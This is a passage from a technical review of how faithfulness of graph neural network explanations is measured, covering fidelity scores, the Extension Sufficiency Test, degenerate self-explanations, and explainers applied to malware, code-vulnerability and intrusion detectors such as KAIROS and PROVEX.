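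*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proposes variants of the fidelity scores that delete random edges instead of a whole part of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues use settings in which RFid⁻ deletes each edge outside the explanation with probability 0.9, and RFid⁺ deletes each edge inside it with probability 0.1. In the simplest form, each score is the share of random draws in which the prediction changes.

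### Perfect scores for incomplete explanations

The example detector raises an alert when A occurs with B or C, and all five edges are present on the server. Since the rule is known, anyone can work out the scores of each possible explanation.

| Explanation | Fid⁻ (best 0) | Fid⁺ (best 1) | RFid⁻ (best 0) | RFid⁺ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.100 |
| A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
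| A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.109 |
| All five edges | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.109 |
| D, E | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

The scores correctly reject A alone and the two irrelevant edges. But A with B and A with C, either of which an explainer such as GNNExplainer may return, both get perfect Fid⁻ and Fid⁺ scores. An analyst who sees A with B does not learn that the shell contacted an outside address, and so may not block that address, while one who sees A with C does not learn that the shell read the password file, and may leave the passwords unchanged.

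RFid⁺ is slightly higher for A, B and C together, because the alert also stops in the rare draws that delete both B and C. But detecting a difference of 0.009 would take thousands of draws, and the whole graph scores the same as the three relevant edges.

In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues proved a result that explains these scores. An explanation has the best possible sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant explanation, which is a minimal part of the graph that guarantees the prediction. Its necessity is above zero exactly when it overlaps with every such part. The explanation made of edges A and B meets this condition because it shares edge A with the alternative, edges A and C. Suppose an alert requires only that some process read the password file, and two unrelated processes did. An explanation that names one of them is sufficient, but its necessity is zero because removing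 the named process leaves the other, which still triggers the alert.

For rules like these, removing the explanation reveals an omitted cause only if the explanation and that cause share no edges. The steps of an intrusion often branch from one point of entry, as B and C do here, and the necessity score is least informative in such cases.

### Graphs unlike anything in training

A written rule gives a definite answer for any graph, but a trained GNN may be unreliable on graphs very different from its training data, which is known as the out-of-distribution problem. A detector trained on complete audit logs, for example, has never processed a log with only two events. If its alert disappears when only events A and B remain, the explanation may be insufficient, or the model may be responding erratically to such a small graph. *GInX-Eval* argues that the problem is worse for graphs than for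 other data because graphs are discrete.

The error can also make an explanation seem better than it is. If a malware detector labelled every tiny graph "malicious", any small piece of a malicious program would look sufficient.

Tai and colleagues point out that Fid⁻ is more reliable than Fid⁺ for self-explainable GNNs. Fid⁻ tests the model on the explanatory subgraph alone, and the model has processed such subgraphs during training. Fid⁺ tests it on what remains after the explanation is removed, which it has never trained on.

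Deleting edges at random helps if the result stays close to an ordinary graph, but RFid⁻ with a probability of 0.9 still removes most of the graph around the explanation. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) instead tests sufficiency on random graphs that contain the explanation and part of the rest of the original graph. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses the usual scores only to compare explainers under the same deletions and at the same explanation size. That restriction is sensible, but the deletions may not affect all explainers equally, because a connected subgraph probably looks more like a real log than the same number of scattered edges does.

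Comparing explanations of the same size matters because larger ones pass the sufficiency test more easily. In Tai and colleagues' experiments, a graph attention network had an excellent Fid⁻ of 0.37% on a set of molecules. It achieved this by keeping 89% of the total edge weight, so a chemist would still have to examine almost the entire molecule.

### Built-in explanations compared with random subgraphs

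A self-explainable GNN computes its prediction from its explanation. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) made an early test of whether this guarantees that the explanation is faithful. They trained four models, three of them based on prototypes, on two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs. For each explanation, they also drew a random subgraph of the same size and ran the same tests on it.

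The GISST model was 87% accurate at predicting which molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. Keeping only its explanations changed 29% of its predictions, compared with 21% for keeping only random subgraphs. Removing its explanations changed 16%, compared with 20% for removing random subgraphs, so the explanations did worse than random subgraphs on both tests. One of the prototype models classified a set of artificial graphs perfectly, yet removing its explanations changed only 1% of its predictions, while removing random subgraphs changed 50%. But for a related prototype model on the same graphs, keeping only the explanations changed 21% of predictions, compared with 57% for keeping only random subgraphs, which is a better result.

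The researchers suggest that a prototype model's explanation may be faithful to the prototypes but become less so when translated into nodes and edges. They call their findings preliminary, and some of the datasets are small. One has 188 molecules, with about 19 for testing, and its results varied widely between runs. For now, the study is most useful for its method, because a faithfulness score means little without a baseline. The values of 0.82 and 0.15 for KAIROS would be easier to judge next to those of random subgraphs of the same size.

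### The green and violet nodes

Built-in explanations can also be degenerate, with an irrelevant part of the graph serving as a code for the prediction. The main example in the 2026 paper by Azzolin and colleagues is an artificial task in which the model must report whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. The red and blue nodes are connected at random. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, connected to nothing. These two nodes cannot help solve the task because they are the same in every graph.

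Suppose the extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then passes on only the violet node if there are more blue ones and only the green node otherwise. The classifier learns that violet means "yes" and green means "no". This model is always right, but its explanation for a "yes" presents the violet node as the reason, when the model decided by counting red and blue nodes. Another model could swap the meanings of violet and green and be just as accurate.

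The paper's theorem about such models covers GSAT, SMGNN, CAL and two similar designs. It assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that the extractor either keeps or drops each node, that the explanation is never empty, and that every graph contains a set of recurring nodes, one for each label. Under these conditions, a model that uses the recurring nodes as a code for its predictions can reach the lowest possible expected loss.

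For GSAT and SMGNN, the reason is the penalty on explanation size. In a graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, an explanation needs 41 blue nodes to guarantee a blue majority regardless of which other nodes are present. The violet node alone incurs one forty-first of that penalty and leads to the same prediction. CAL has no size penalty, but its additional loss terms do not rule out the code either.

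A second theorem extends the result to recurring subgraphs that need not appear in every graph. Here the false explanation does at least as well as the true one, provided it is no larger. On the server, SMGNN's size penalty for D, the login service's log entry, is half its penalty for A and B together. Routine events such as log entries and temporary files probably appear in almost every record of a server, so provenance graphs may contain many possible codes. The researchers tested only the classification of whole graphs, but they give an example of how the same can happen when a model classifies single nodes.

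The theorems show that a degenerate solution exists and that the loss does not penalize it. Experiments are needed to determine whether training finds such a solution.

### False explanations produced on purpose

The researchers first checked whether they could force a model to give false explanations. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded the extractor for selecting nodes they had chosen in advance, none of which reveals the correct label. These were green or violet nodes in the coloured graphs, particular background patches in the digits, hydrogen or carbon atoms in the molecules, and a comma or full stop in the sentences.

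When GSAT, DIR and SMGNN were each trained on all four kinds of data, the explanations matched the chosen nodes with a score of at least 92% in 11 of the 12 combinations. SMGNN scored 59% on sentences, where the test sentences were much shorter than those in training, but 96.5% on sentences of the usual length. Accuracy fell by two percentage points at most, and on the digits it rose by 5 points for SMGNN and 53 for DIR, which had trained poorly without the false explanations. Only someone who controls the training, such as the supplier of a detector, can make a model give false explanations in this way.

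These models are a good test of the faithfulness scores, because every score should reject their explanations. Azzolin and colleagues allowed each test up to 50 altered versions of a graph. A sufficiency test rejected the explanation if any of them changed the prediction. The table gives the range over the three models, and the ideal value is 100. The last column shows the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which the paper introduces.

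| Data | Fid⁻, % rejected | Fid⁺, % rejected | RFid⁻, % rejected | EST, % rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| Digits | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

RFid⁻ caught nearly every false explanation on the digits but almost none on the sentences, so an auditor would need to know which kinds of data it works on before relying on a good score. The coloured graphs show why the data matters, because RFid⁻ deletes only edges, which leaves the numbers of red and blue nodes unchanged.

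The green node can pass both Fid⁻ and Fid⁺. A graph that contains only a green node has no red or blue nodes, so blue is not in the majority and the answer is still "no". Without the green node, the classifier receives neither of its two code words and cannot give a clear answer. The node therefore looks necessary, and in a sense it is, because the classifier does read it. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity tests are unsuited to finding degenerate explanations, though they may help with other faults.

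### The Extension Sufficiency Test

EST keeps the explanation fixed and varies everything else:

EST(R, G) = the largest difference between f(G) and f(G′), over all graphs G′ that contain R and lie within G

Trying all these graphs would take too long, so the test samples them. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability ½, then does the same for the remaining edges. Many other scores average over their samples, but EST uses the worst case because an average could hide one revealing graph among many uninformative ones.

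Suppose a self-explainable detector applies the usual rule on the server and passes on edge D as its code for an attack. Each of the other four edges can be kept or dropped, so 16 graphs contain D. Ten of them lack the combination that triggers an alert. A few random draws will almost certainly include one of these ten and show that D was not sufficient.

The test requires only permission to submit altered graphs and see the results, so a customer could in principle run it on a supplier's detector. With 50 samples, each alert takes about 50 runs of the detector, which is practical for an audit but perhaps not for a whole queue of alerts.

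In the experiments, EST rejected about half of the false explanations even on the data where some other scores rejected almost none. With more samples, its rejection rate for GSAT on the coloured graphs rose to about 65%, while the other tests gained little or levelled off at about 17%. A single passing result is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model, at least on data like these.

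EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because its altered graphs may be unlike any the model was trained on. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they think wrongly rejecting an explanation does less harm than deceiving a user. To measure how often this happens, they trained models to give explanations that contained all the relevant information. EST rejected 1% of these on the coloured graphs and between 1% and 7% on the digits. A score that replaces the explanation's surroundings with those from another graph rejected between 35% and 93%, so its rejections are weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. EST might wrongly reject more explanations on provenance graphs, where random deletions can produce impossible logs, such as one in which a shell that was never started reads a file.

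EST is also blind to redundancy. An explanation that consists of the entire graph always passes, since nothing remains to vary.

It also does not solve the problem of A with B. The paper proves that a complete search over all extensions accepts every prime implicant explanation, and A with B is one. The alert remains whatever happens to C, so the test does not detect that C is missing from the explanation.

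Suppose the detector in the server example passes on E, the temporary file, as its code for a quiet server. No deletion can turn a quiet record into an alert under this rule, so the false explanation passes EST and every other sufficiency test that only deletes. Showing that E is not sufficient would require adding A and B to the record and observing that the prediction changes although E is still there. This matters to a SOC that wants to know why a detector missed an attack.

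### Degenerate explanations under ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same models without instructing them to give false explanations, but tuned the settings to produce short ones. On the coloured graphs, DIR kept as little as 1% of the nodes. On the digits and the molecules, DIR became too inaccurate to analyse, which left ten combinations of model and dataset. The descriptions of the explanations are based on inspections of individual training runs.

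| Data | Model | Accuracy, % | EST, % rejected | What the explanations contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | One red or one blue node |
| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | The violet node, or one blue node |
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background |
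| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | Single common atoms |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | Single common atoms |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole sentence |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation and filler words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Words that express emotion |

In seven of the ten combinations, EST rejected about half or more of the explanations. Some of these were less bad than the violet node. A single blue node at least shows the right colour, but not that the model had to count. For the molecules, the researchers say it is hard to judge by inspection whether the explanations are faithful.

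Self-explainable GNNs sometimes succeeded. GSAT found the digits, and SMGNN picked out the words that make a film review positive or negative. GSAT also got a perfect result on sentences, but only because the test does not detect redundancy, and an explanation that repeats the whole sentence explains nothing. There were therefore two clear successes in ten, on data chosen partly to expose the fault. This proportion is weak evidence about security detectors, which the paper does not test, but it shows that building an explanation into a model does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

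The usual scores were unreliable here too. In one run of SMGNN on the coloured graphs, the explanations for "no" consisted of green and violet nodes. EST rejected 99% of them and Fid⁻ rejected none.

The penalty that keeps explanations brief seems to be an important cause, but weakening it creates a different fault. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that a weak penalty lets irrelevant edges into the explanation, and that these edges differ between models trained from different random seeds. Combining the explanations of several models reduced the problem. A designer therefore has to choose a penalty strong enough to exclude irrelevant edges, but not so strong that the explanation may be only a code for the predicted label. Accuracy is a poor guide to this choice because it can stay high in both cases.

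### When a model explains its own explanation

When a self-explainable GNN receives only its own explanatory subgraph as input, it often selects a different subgraph, although one might expect the same selection if the first subgraph contained what the model needs. Tai and colleagues (2026) fed each model's explanation back into the same model and compared the two sets of edge scores. Some edges dropped out of the explanation and others entered it, although the model's weights had not changed. Researchers call this self-inconsistency, and it has appeared in all the main types of self-explainable GNN.

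The direct cause is message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the representations of its two end nodes, which depend on their neighbours. Suppose the extractor scores B high and C low on the first pass. On the second pass, the shell receives a much weaker message from the outside address, which changes the shell's representation and may change B's score.

This does not explain why some edges keep their scores. On data where the relevant edges are known, the relevant edges mostly kept their scores, and the changes occurred among irrelevant ones. Tai and colleagues propose that the model learns a fixed signal marking some edges as important or unimportant, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. As this hypothesis predicts, the scores of relevant edges also depended more on their surroundings when the penalty on size was very strong. They acknowledge that they infer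 the signals from the model's behaviour and have not proved the cause.

The proposed correction, self-denoising, lowers the score of each edge according to how much it changed:

corrected score = first score × (1 − η · change), or 0 if this is negative

The user chooses η, and values of 0.5 or 1 usually worked well. With η = 1, an irrelevant edge that scores 0.8 on the first pass and 0.3 on the second ends up at 0.4. A relevant edge that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7 and now ranks higher. The correction requires one more run of the model but no new training, and it added 4% to 6% to the computing time. Combining the explanations of five separately trained models added about 400%.

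With the standard GIN network, self-denoising improved the match with the known relevant edges in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 percentage points, and many were below one. Fid⁻ improved in some cases and worsened in others. For the graph attention network on the molecules mentioned above, Fid⁻ rose from 0.37% to 1.22%, which may reflect a less faithful explanation or just a shorter one. The evidence for the correction therefore mainly concerns plausibility, and it comes from molecules and artificial graphs where the researchers had reason to trust the known relevant edges.

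A more demanding remedy is to train for consistency. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, add a loss that penalises differences between the two explanations and fine-tune the extractor and classifier. This often improved the explanations more than self-denoising did, but it changes the detector, so a SOC would have to test the detector again.

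*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* ties self-consistency closely to faithfulness, and Tai, Zhong and colleagues write on its project page that faithfulness implies self-consistency. The implication can fail if faithfulness means only that the prediction stays the same, as it does there. For example, a detector might select edges A, B and D from the full record, then select only A and B when given those three edges. The alert would be the same each time, but the explanations would differ.

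Consistency does not establish faithfulness either. If the model that counts colours receives only its green node, it finds no blue majority and selects the green node again. Its explanation is perfectly consistent, even though the green node did not affect the count.

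## What explainers have shown on malware, vulnerabilities and intrusions

A study of explanations in security can check whether an explanation is faithful to the detector, whether it matches the documented cause of an attack or a programming error, and whether it helps a person do their job. Most studies measure faithfulness, usually by deleting parts of the graph and rerunning the detector. Fewer compare explanations with a known cause, and those that do often cover only a few examples. Hardly any test whether explanations help analysts, although most of the papers give that as their reason for explaining alerts.

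### Twelve explainers on vulnerable code

*Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of twelve explainers on three GNNs that detect security flaws in source code. Devign was trained on C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, ReVeal on patched flaws from Chromium and Debian, and BGNN4VD on code from Java projects such as Tomcat. Three of the explainers, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Graph-LRP (a decomposition method that scores paths), were made for graphs, and the other nine were general methods for neural networks.

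To test faithfulness, the researchers ranked the nodes of each graph by importance, deleted between 1% and 75% of them, most important first, and recorded how far the detector's performance fell. A larger area under the resulting curve indicates a more faithful explanation. They also ranked the nodes at random for comparison.

| Ranking of nodes | Devign | ReVeal | BGNN4VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
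| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

On ReVeal, eleven of the twelve explainers did worse than the random ranking. The exception was CAM (class activation maps), which scores nodes by how strongly their last-layer features contribute to the output. On the Java code, however, CAM also did worse than random. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the best method on the Java code but among the worst on ReVeal.

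The random ranking may have had an unfair advantage. Random nodes are scattered over the graph, so deleting them probably breaks more connections than deleting the same number of neighbouring nodes, and the detector may then fail because the graph is now so unusual. The eleven explainers may therefore still have been informative, but the result gives no reason to trust them on that detector. Devign presents a different problem, because in the researchers' reconstruction it was right only 55.7% of the time on data with equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions. It had therefore learned little that an explainer could find.

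Many explainers gave the most importance to the root of the syntax tree, which represents a whole function. Ganz and colleagues tested this by deleting the root nodes. Accuracy fell by 8% for BGNN4VD, 5% for ReVeal and not at all for Devign, so they concluded that the explainers gave these nodes more weight than the detectors did.

Other results point to faults in the detectors. Whether code is safe often depends on how data flows through it, such as from a user's input to a sensitive command. Yet SmoothGrad, the most faithful method on the Java code by the deletion test, gave high importance only to edges that record syntax, in both vulnerable and safe code. Ganz and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned accidental features of their datasets.

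They nevertheless recommend GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating flaws, because these methods give shorter explanations and highlight meaningful edges more often. This advice is reasonable for a developer who wants somewhere to start reading, but poor for someone checking whether the detector is sound. If the detector relies on grammar, an explanation that highlights the flow of data hides that fault.

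In one good example, BGNN4VD had correctly flagged a flaw in the chat server Openfire that let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. The top 10% of nodes, ranked by SmoothGrad, formed a path from the function that receives a web request, through the parameter that holds the address, to an `if` statement where a programmer would expect a check on the input. This path agrees with the documented flaw, but it is a single case. The researchers did not test the explanations with security experts and considered such a study intractable.

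### ILLUMINATI and its joint masks

ILLUMINATI, designed by He and colleagues, scores nodes, edges and attributes together. An explainer that returns only edges can miss a dangerous line of code, and one that returns only nodes can miss the keyword that makes the line dangerous. Like GNNExplainer, ILLUMINATI learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent, but it also learns a separate weight for each attribute of each node. GNNExplainer gives an attribute the same weight wherever it occurs, so it cannot show that the keyword `free` matters on line 12 but not elsewhere.

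ILLUMINATI then derives the importance of nodes from these masks. A message from node i to node j gets the score

message score = (weight of the edge from i to j) × (attribute score of i)

If the edge has a weight of 0.9 and the sending node's attributes score 0.8, the message scores 0.72. The method combines the scores of a node's outgoing messages and, separately, those of its incoming messages. The experiments use the larger result as the node's importance. He and colleagues say the method needs no prior knowledge of the detector. That means that, unlike PGExplainer, it does not need the detector's internal representations, but it still needs gradients.

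The main example in the ILLUMINATI paper is a program that releases the same memory on lines 9 and 12. GNNExplainer returned two edges leading into node 9, and PGM-Explainer returned nodes 5, 9 and 11, so both missed node 12. ILLUMINATI returned nodes 9 and 12 and the keyword `free`. A programmer needs to see both lines because releasing the memory once is harmless. However, the example shows only that ILLUMINATI's explanation matches the known cause of the bug, and the comparison is fair to the other explainers only if the detector used both lines.

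The larger experiment measured how often the model made the same prediction from the explanatory subgraph alone as from the full graph. It covered three kinds of memory error in C and C++ programs and two kinds of flaw in smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. A reentrancy flaw, for example, lets an attacker withdraw funds repeatedly before the contract updates the balance.

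| Flaw | PGM-Explainer, % kept | GNNExplainer, % kept | PGExplainer, % kept | ILLUMINATI, % kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 61.3 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 93.4 |
| Infinite loop | 58.6 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 78.2 |
| Double free | 79.6 | 81.7 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| Use after free | 74.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 80.8 |
| NULL pointer | 72.2 | 85.0 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

He and colleagues summarise this as 87.6% for ILLUMINATI against 77.3% for other methods, where the second figure is the average of all three. PGExplainer, the best of the three, averages 83.6%, about four percentage points below ILLUMINATI, and it scored higher than ILLUMINATI on double-free errors.

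These percentages also make the explanations look better than they are. The code explanations contained six nodes, while the graphs averaged between 9 and 18. The code detectors also label an empty graph "benign", so if half of the test programs receive that label, an empty explanation would preserve 50% of the predictions. He and colleagues did not test random subgraphs, so it is unclear how much of the 87.6% is due to the explainer.

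A second measurement avoids part of this problem. It uses only graphs whose label differs from that of an empty graph, and counts the nodes needed to restore the prediction. For NULL-pointer errors, ILLUMINATI needed an average of 1.4 nodes out of 9.8, half as many as GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. For double-free errors, it needed 6.4 out of 13.0, slightly more than PGExplainer's 5.9. ILLUMINATI's explanations did worse on necessity than on sufficiency. After the researchers removed them, 72% of the double-free and 49% of the NULL-pointer predictions stayed the same.

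### A plausible explanation that failed and an odd one that passed

Plausibility and faithfulness diverge in two of He and colleagues' case studies on security data. In the first, a program uses memory after releasing it. ILLUMINATI's explanation highlighted what a programmer would, which the researchers took as a sign that the model reasons as people do. But when the detector received only the explanatory subgraph, its probability for "vulnerable" fell from 0.980 to 0.014. The other three explainers did no better. The detector may have responded erratically to such a small graph, but a subgraph that loses nearly all of the probability cannot support a claim about how the model reasons.

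In the second case, a program uses a pointer that holds no valid address (NULL). The explanation highlighted the line that sets the pointer to NULL and the condition on line 6, but not line 7, which the researchers regard as a key statement. A programmer would not expect this, yet the subgraph kept a probability of 0.997 out of 1.000. This happened because each flawed program in the training data has a repaired twin. This program's twin has `!=` in its condition, so a detector can tell the two apart by that condition without following the pointer. Line 7 does not help the detector because such statements occur in both vulnerable and safe code.

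The odd explanation was more useful than the plausible one, at least to the people who maintain the detector. That explanation and the finding that one or two nodes were often enough for the prediction led He and colleagues to conclude that this detector should not be trusted, despite its 84% accuracy. A developer trying to repair the program would have found the plausible explanation more useful.

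Comparing different masks also showed what the detectors relied on. For NULL-pointer errors, node scores based on attributes alone kept 95.5% of the code detector's predictions, against 80.2% for scores based on edges alone. For reentrancy flaws, attribute scores kept 67.4% of the contract detector's predictions and edge scores kept 83.4%. The code detector therefore seems to depend more on keywords and the contract detector more on structure. An attacker might find keywords easier to change without being noticed, as He and colleagues point out.

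The researchers also used the method on wrong predictions. One harmless program set off a false alarm because it called `printLine`, a function that usually prints a variable. The detector had learned to associate using variables with danger, but could not detect that this variable still held a valid address. They suggest adding training examples in which a program uses a variable several times without releasing it.

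All of this code comes from Juliet, a collection of labelled test programs published by the US standards agency NIST. A Devign detector identified double-free errors in Juliet with 94.9% accuracy, while the version Ganz and colleagues trained on code from FFmpeg and QEMU was 55.7% accurate. The two experiments differ in more than their data, but clear explanations for short test programs are weak evidence that explanations will be as clear for large software projects.

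### Gradient methods on malware

Research on malware has mostly used control-flow graphs, whose nodes are blocks of instructions. Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues designed an explainer for these graphs, *CFGExplainer*, which works in two stages. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also describes these stages. First, a neural network learns to score each block's importance from the representation that the malware detector computed for it. The explainer then uses these scores to prune the graph to a small subgraph. An analyst can look up the instructions in the remaining blocks more easily than from a list of edges.

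*A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (2023) reports that CFGExplainer outperformed GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and PGExplainer on this task. CFGExplainer's designers ran the comparison, and a method built for one kind of graph should do well on that kind.

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware Analysis* (Warmsley, Waagen and colleagues, 2022) compared general explainers on the control-flow graphs of real malware. Gradient methods needed less computing and scored better on fidelity and sparsity (how little of the graph an explanation keeps) than methods that alter the graph, such as GNNExplainer, even though the latter were designed to account for graph structure.

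A more recent study supports the same conclusion. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer GNN on 2,146 malicious and 510 harmless programs. They used a tool called angr to recover each program's control-flow graph, which maps the paths the program can take, and encoded the instructions in each block of code as 64 numbers. The detector was right in 94.74% of cases, but labelling every program malicious would have been right for 81% of the collection. The harmless programs also came from a different source than the malicious ones, so the detector could have learned differences between the sources.

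The researchers then kept only the edges an explainer ranked highest, from 5% to 95% of each graph's edges, and measured the detector's accuracy on the reduced graphs. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive signals) and plain gradients did best. PGExplainer came next, and GNNExplainer came last. The same three gradient methods also did best on sufficiency and necessity.

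Two studies of malware therefore favour gradients, but gradients do not do better on all security data. On ReVeal, the detector for C code, Ganz and colleagues found that plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random rankings. In their own survey, Shokouhinejad and colleagues recommend the path-scoring method GNN-LRP for malware detection, but not the built-in model GSAT. Ganz and colleagues, who call the path-scoring method Graph-LRP, found that on source code it did no better than random rankings in one case and only slightly better in the other two.

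### Fragments and connected subgraphs

Part of GNNExplainer's poor result on malware came from the way its edge scores were turned into a subgraph. The usual method keeps the highest-scoring edges, wherever they are in the graph. On a control-flow graph this often produces disconnected fragments, while the detector was trained on graphs that are mostly connected.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues propose growing the subgraph instead. Their procedure starts with the highest-scoring edge, then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that touches the part already selected, until the subgraph reaches the chosen size. This improved accuracy for every explainer. For GNNExplainer, it nearly doubled accuracy whenever the subgraph kept less than 90% of the edges, even though the edge scores were the same.

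A connected piece of a program is also easier for an analyst to read. But the improvement makes the fidelity scores harder to interpret, because a connected subgraph may score better just by looking more like a real program. The study did not test connected subgraphs grown from random scores, which would have separated this effect from that of the explainer's scores. Because the subgraph grows from a single edge, it may also have to include many irrelevant blocks to reach a second malicious routine elsewhere in the program.

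The same researchers combined the rankings of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation into one. When the two methods rank an edge similarly, the combined ranking uses the larger of the two rank values. When they differ greatly, it uses the rank from the method that is more accurate at that explanation size. The combination was more accurate than integrated gradients alone at every size, but the gain was small enough that a SOC could reasonably do without it.

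### Steady scores from changing explanations

The word "consistency" in the study's title has a narrow meaning. The researchers made 20 altered versions of each graph by removing slightly more than 1% of its nodes or edges. They kept the versions for which the detector's prediction and its internal representation of the graph had hardly changed, explained each one, and calculated

Δ = (highest fidelity score) − (lowest fidelity score)

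separately for sufficiency and necessity. A small Δ counts as consistent. The ranges were generally narrow for necessity and somewhat wider for sufficiency.

This measures whether the quality of the explanations stays the same, even if their content changes. On the example server, an explainer might return the shell with the password file on one run and the shell with the outside address on the next. Both explanations have the same fidelity scores, so Δ is 0, but an analyst who received both would not call them consistent.

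Ganz and colleagues measured stability in a way closer to what an analyst would mean by it. They deleted edges at random and counted how many of the 10% most important nodes remained in that group afterwards. Integrated gradients did best on all three code detectors, with an overall agreement of 0.71 to 0.72 on a scale up to 1. But it also spread its scores widely. On ReVeal, about 60% of the nodes accounted for 90% of the total importance, so a person would still have to read most of the function even though the ranking was stable.

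### Looking for missed malware

Explanations can also help developers understand why a malware detector failed. *Anakin* presents an Android malware detector that uses graphs of calls to the operating system's programming interface. The paper uses GNNExplainer to show which kinds of call, and which links between them, influenced a decision. The evaluation covered 26,527 apps, and the paper reports that the explanations helped to analyse why the detector missed some malicious ones.

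This use doesn't require much of an explainer. A developer can treat the highlighted calls as a hypothesis, change the training data or the model, and check whether the detector now catches the app. If the explanation was wrong, the developer has wasted some work, whereas a SOC analyst who closes an alert because of a wrong explanation may never discover the mistake.

### One attack on the CADETS machine

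The most detailed account for intrusions is of PROVEX, a system that Dhanuka and Rastogi added to KAIROS, the detector introduced in *Kairos* (2023). They tested it on the 6 April 2018 attack on the machine CADETS. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 (about one in eleven) had an anomaly score above the threshold, which is far too many to hand to an analyst.

PROVEX narrows it down for each 15-minute window as follows:

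1. It selects the 25 events with the highest anomaly scores.
2. It runs a version of GraphMask on these events and adds up the results, to find the edges that matter for the whole window.
3. It adds up the anomaly scores of the events that each process, file or address took part in, and selects up to 20 of these nodes.
4. It explains the events around each selected node with GNNExplainer and with a new method called VA-TGExplainer.
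5. It writes the results to a report, with the names of processes and files in place of node numbers.

The limit of 25 events per window allows at most 125 explanations across the five windows of the attack, covering about 1% of the events above the threshold. This limit is sensible given how much an analyst can review, but it could leave out an attack step with a moderate score.

In the second step, PROVEX also departs from the original GraphMask by fitting a new mask to each event instead of sharing one network across many examples. In the test by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, masks fitted this way missed most of the edges the model used, so an edge's absence from PROVEX's report is not good evidence that KAIROS ignored it.

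To check the edges that GraphMask ranked highest, Dhanuka and Rastogi removed them one at a time and ran KAIROS again.

| Removed edge | GraphMask score | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell to the file `/tmp/lib.so` | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell to an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Login service to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
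| Scheduler to a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

This is the best evidence in the study, because it tests the detector's behaviour directly and the result is easy to understand. The three edges also correspond to known steps of the attack: running commands, installing a file to keep access, and sending data out. Removing any one of them stopped the alert, so each was necessary with the rest of the graph unchanged. In the invented detector, by contrast, removing either of the shell's two actions left the alert in place. The first three percentages add up to 171%, so the percentages are not shares of the alert.

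However, the test has only five rows, and its two controls are events that hardly anyone would suspect. A harder test would remove other actions by the same shell, or edges with medium scores.

The summary figures for GNNExplainer's explanations, a comprehensiveness (necessity) of 0.82 and a sufficiency gap of 0.15, are harder to use. Dhanuka and Rastogi define both as drops in the model's probability. But KAIROS flags an event when it assigns a very low probability to the event's actual type. If the anomaly score is the usual logarithmic loss, an event above the threshold of 5.016 has a probability below 0.007, which cannot fall by 0.82, so the figures must refer to something else. Elsewhere in the paper, comprehensiveness is the relative drop in the anomaly score, which would make sense here.

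The meaning of "sufficiency" also changes: high values are good in the description of the method but bad in the table of results. A sample report gives a sufficiency of 0.81, which is good by the first definition, but an analyst who applied the second would conclude that the explanation had failed.

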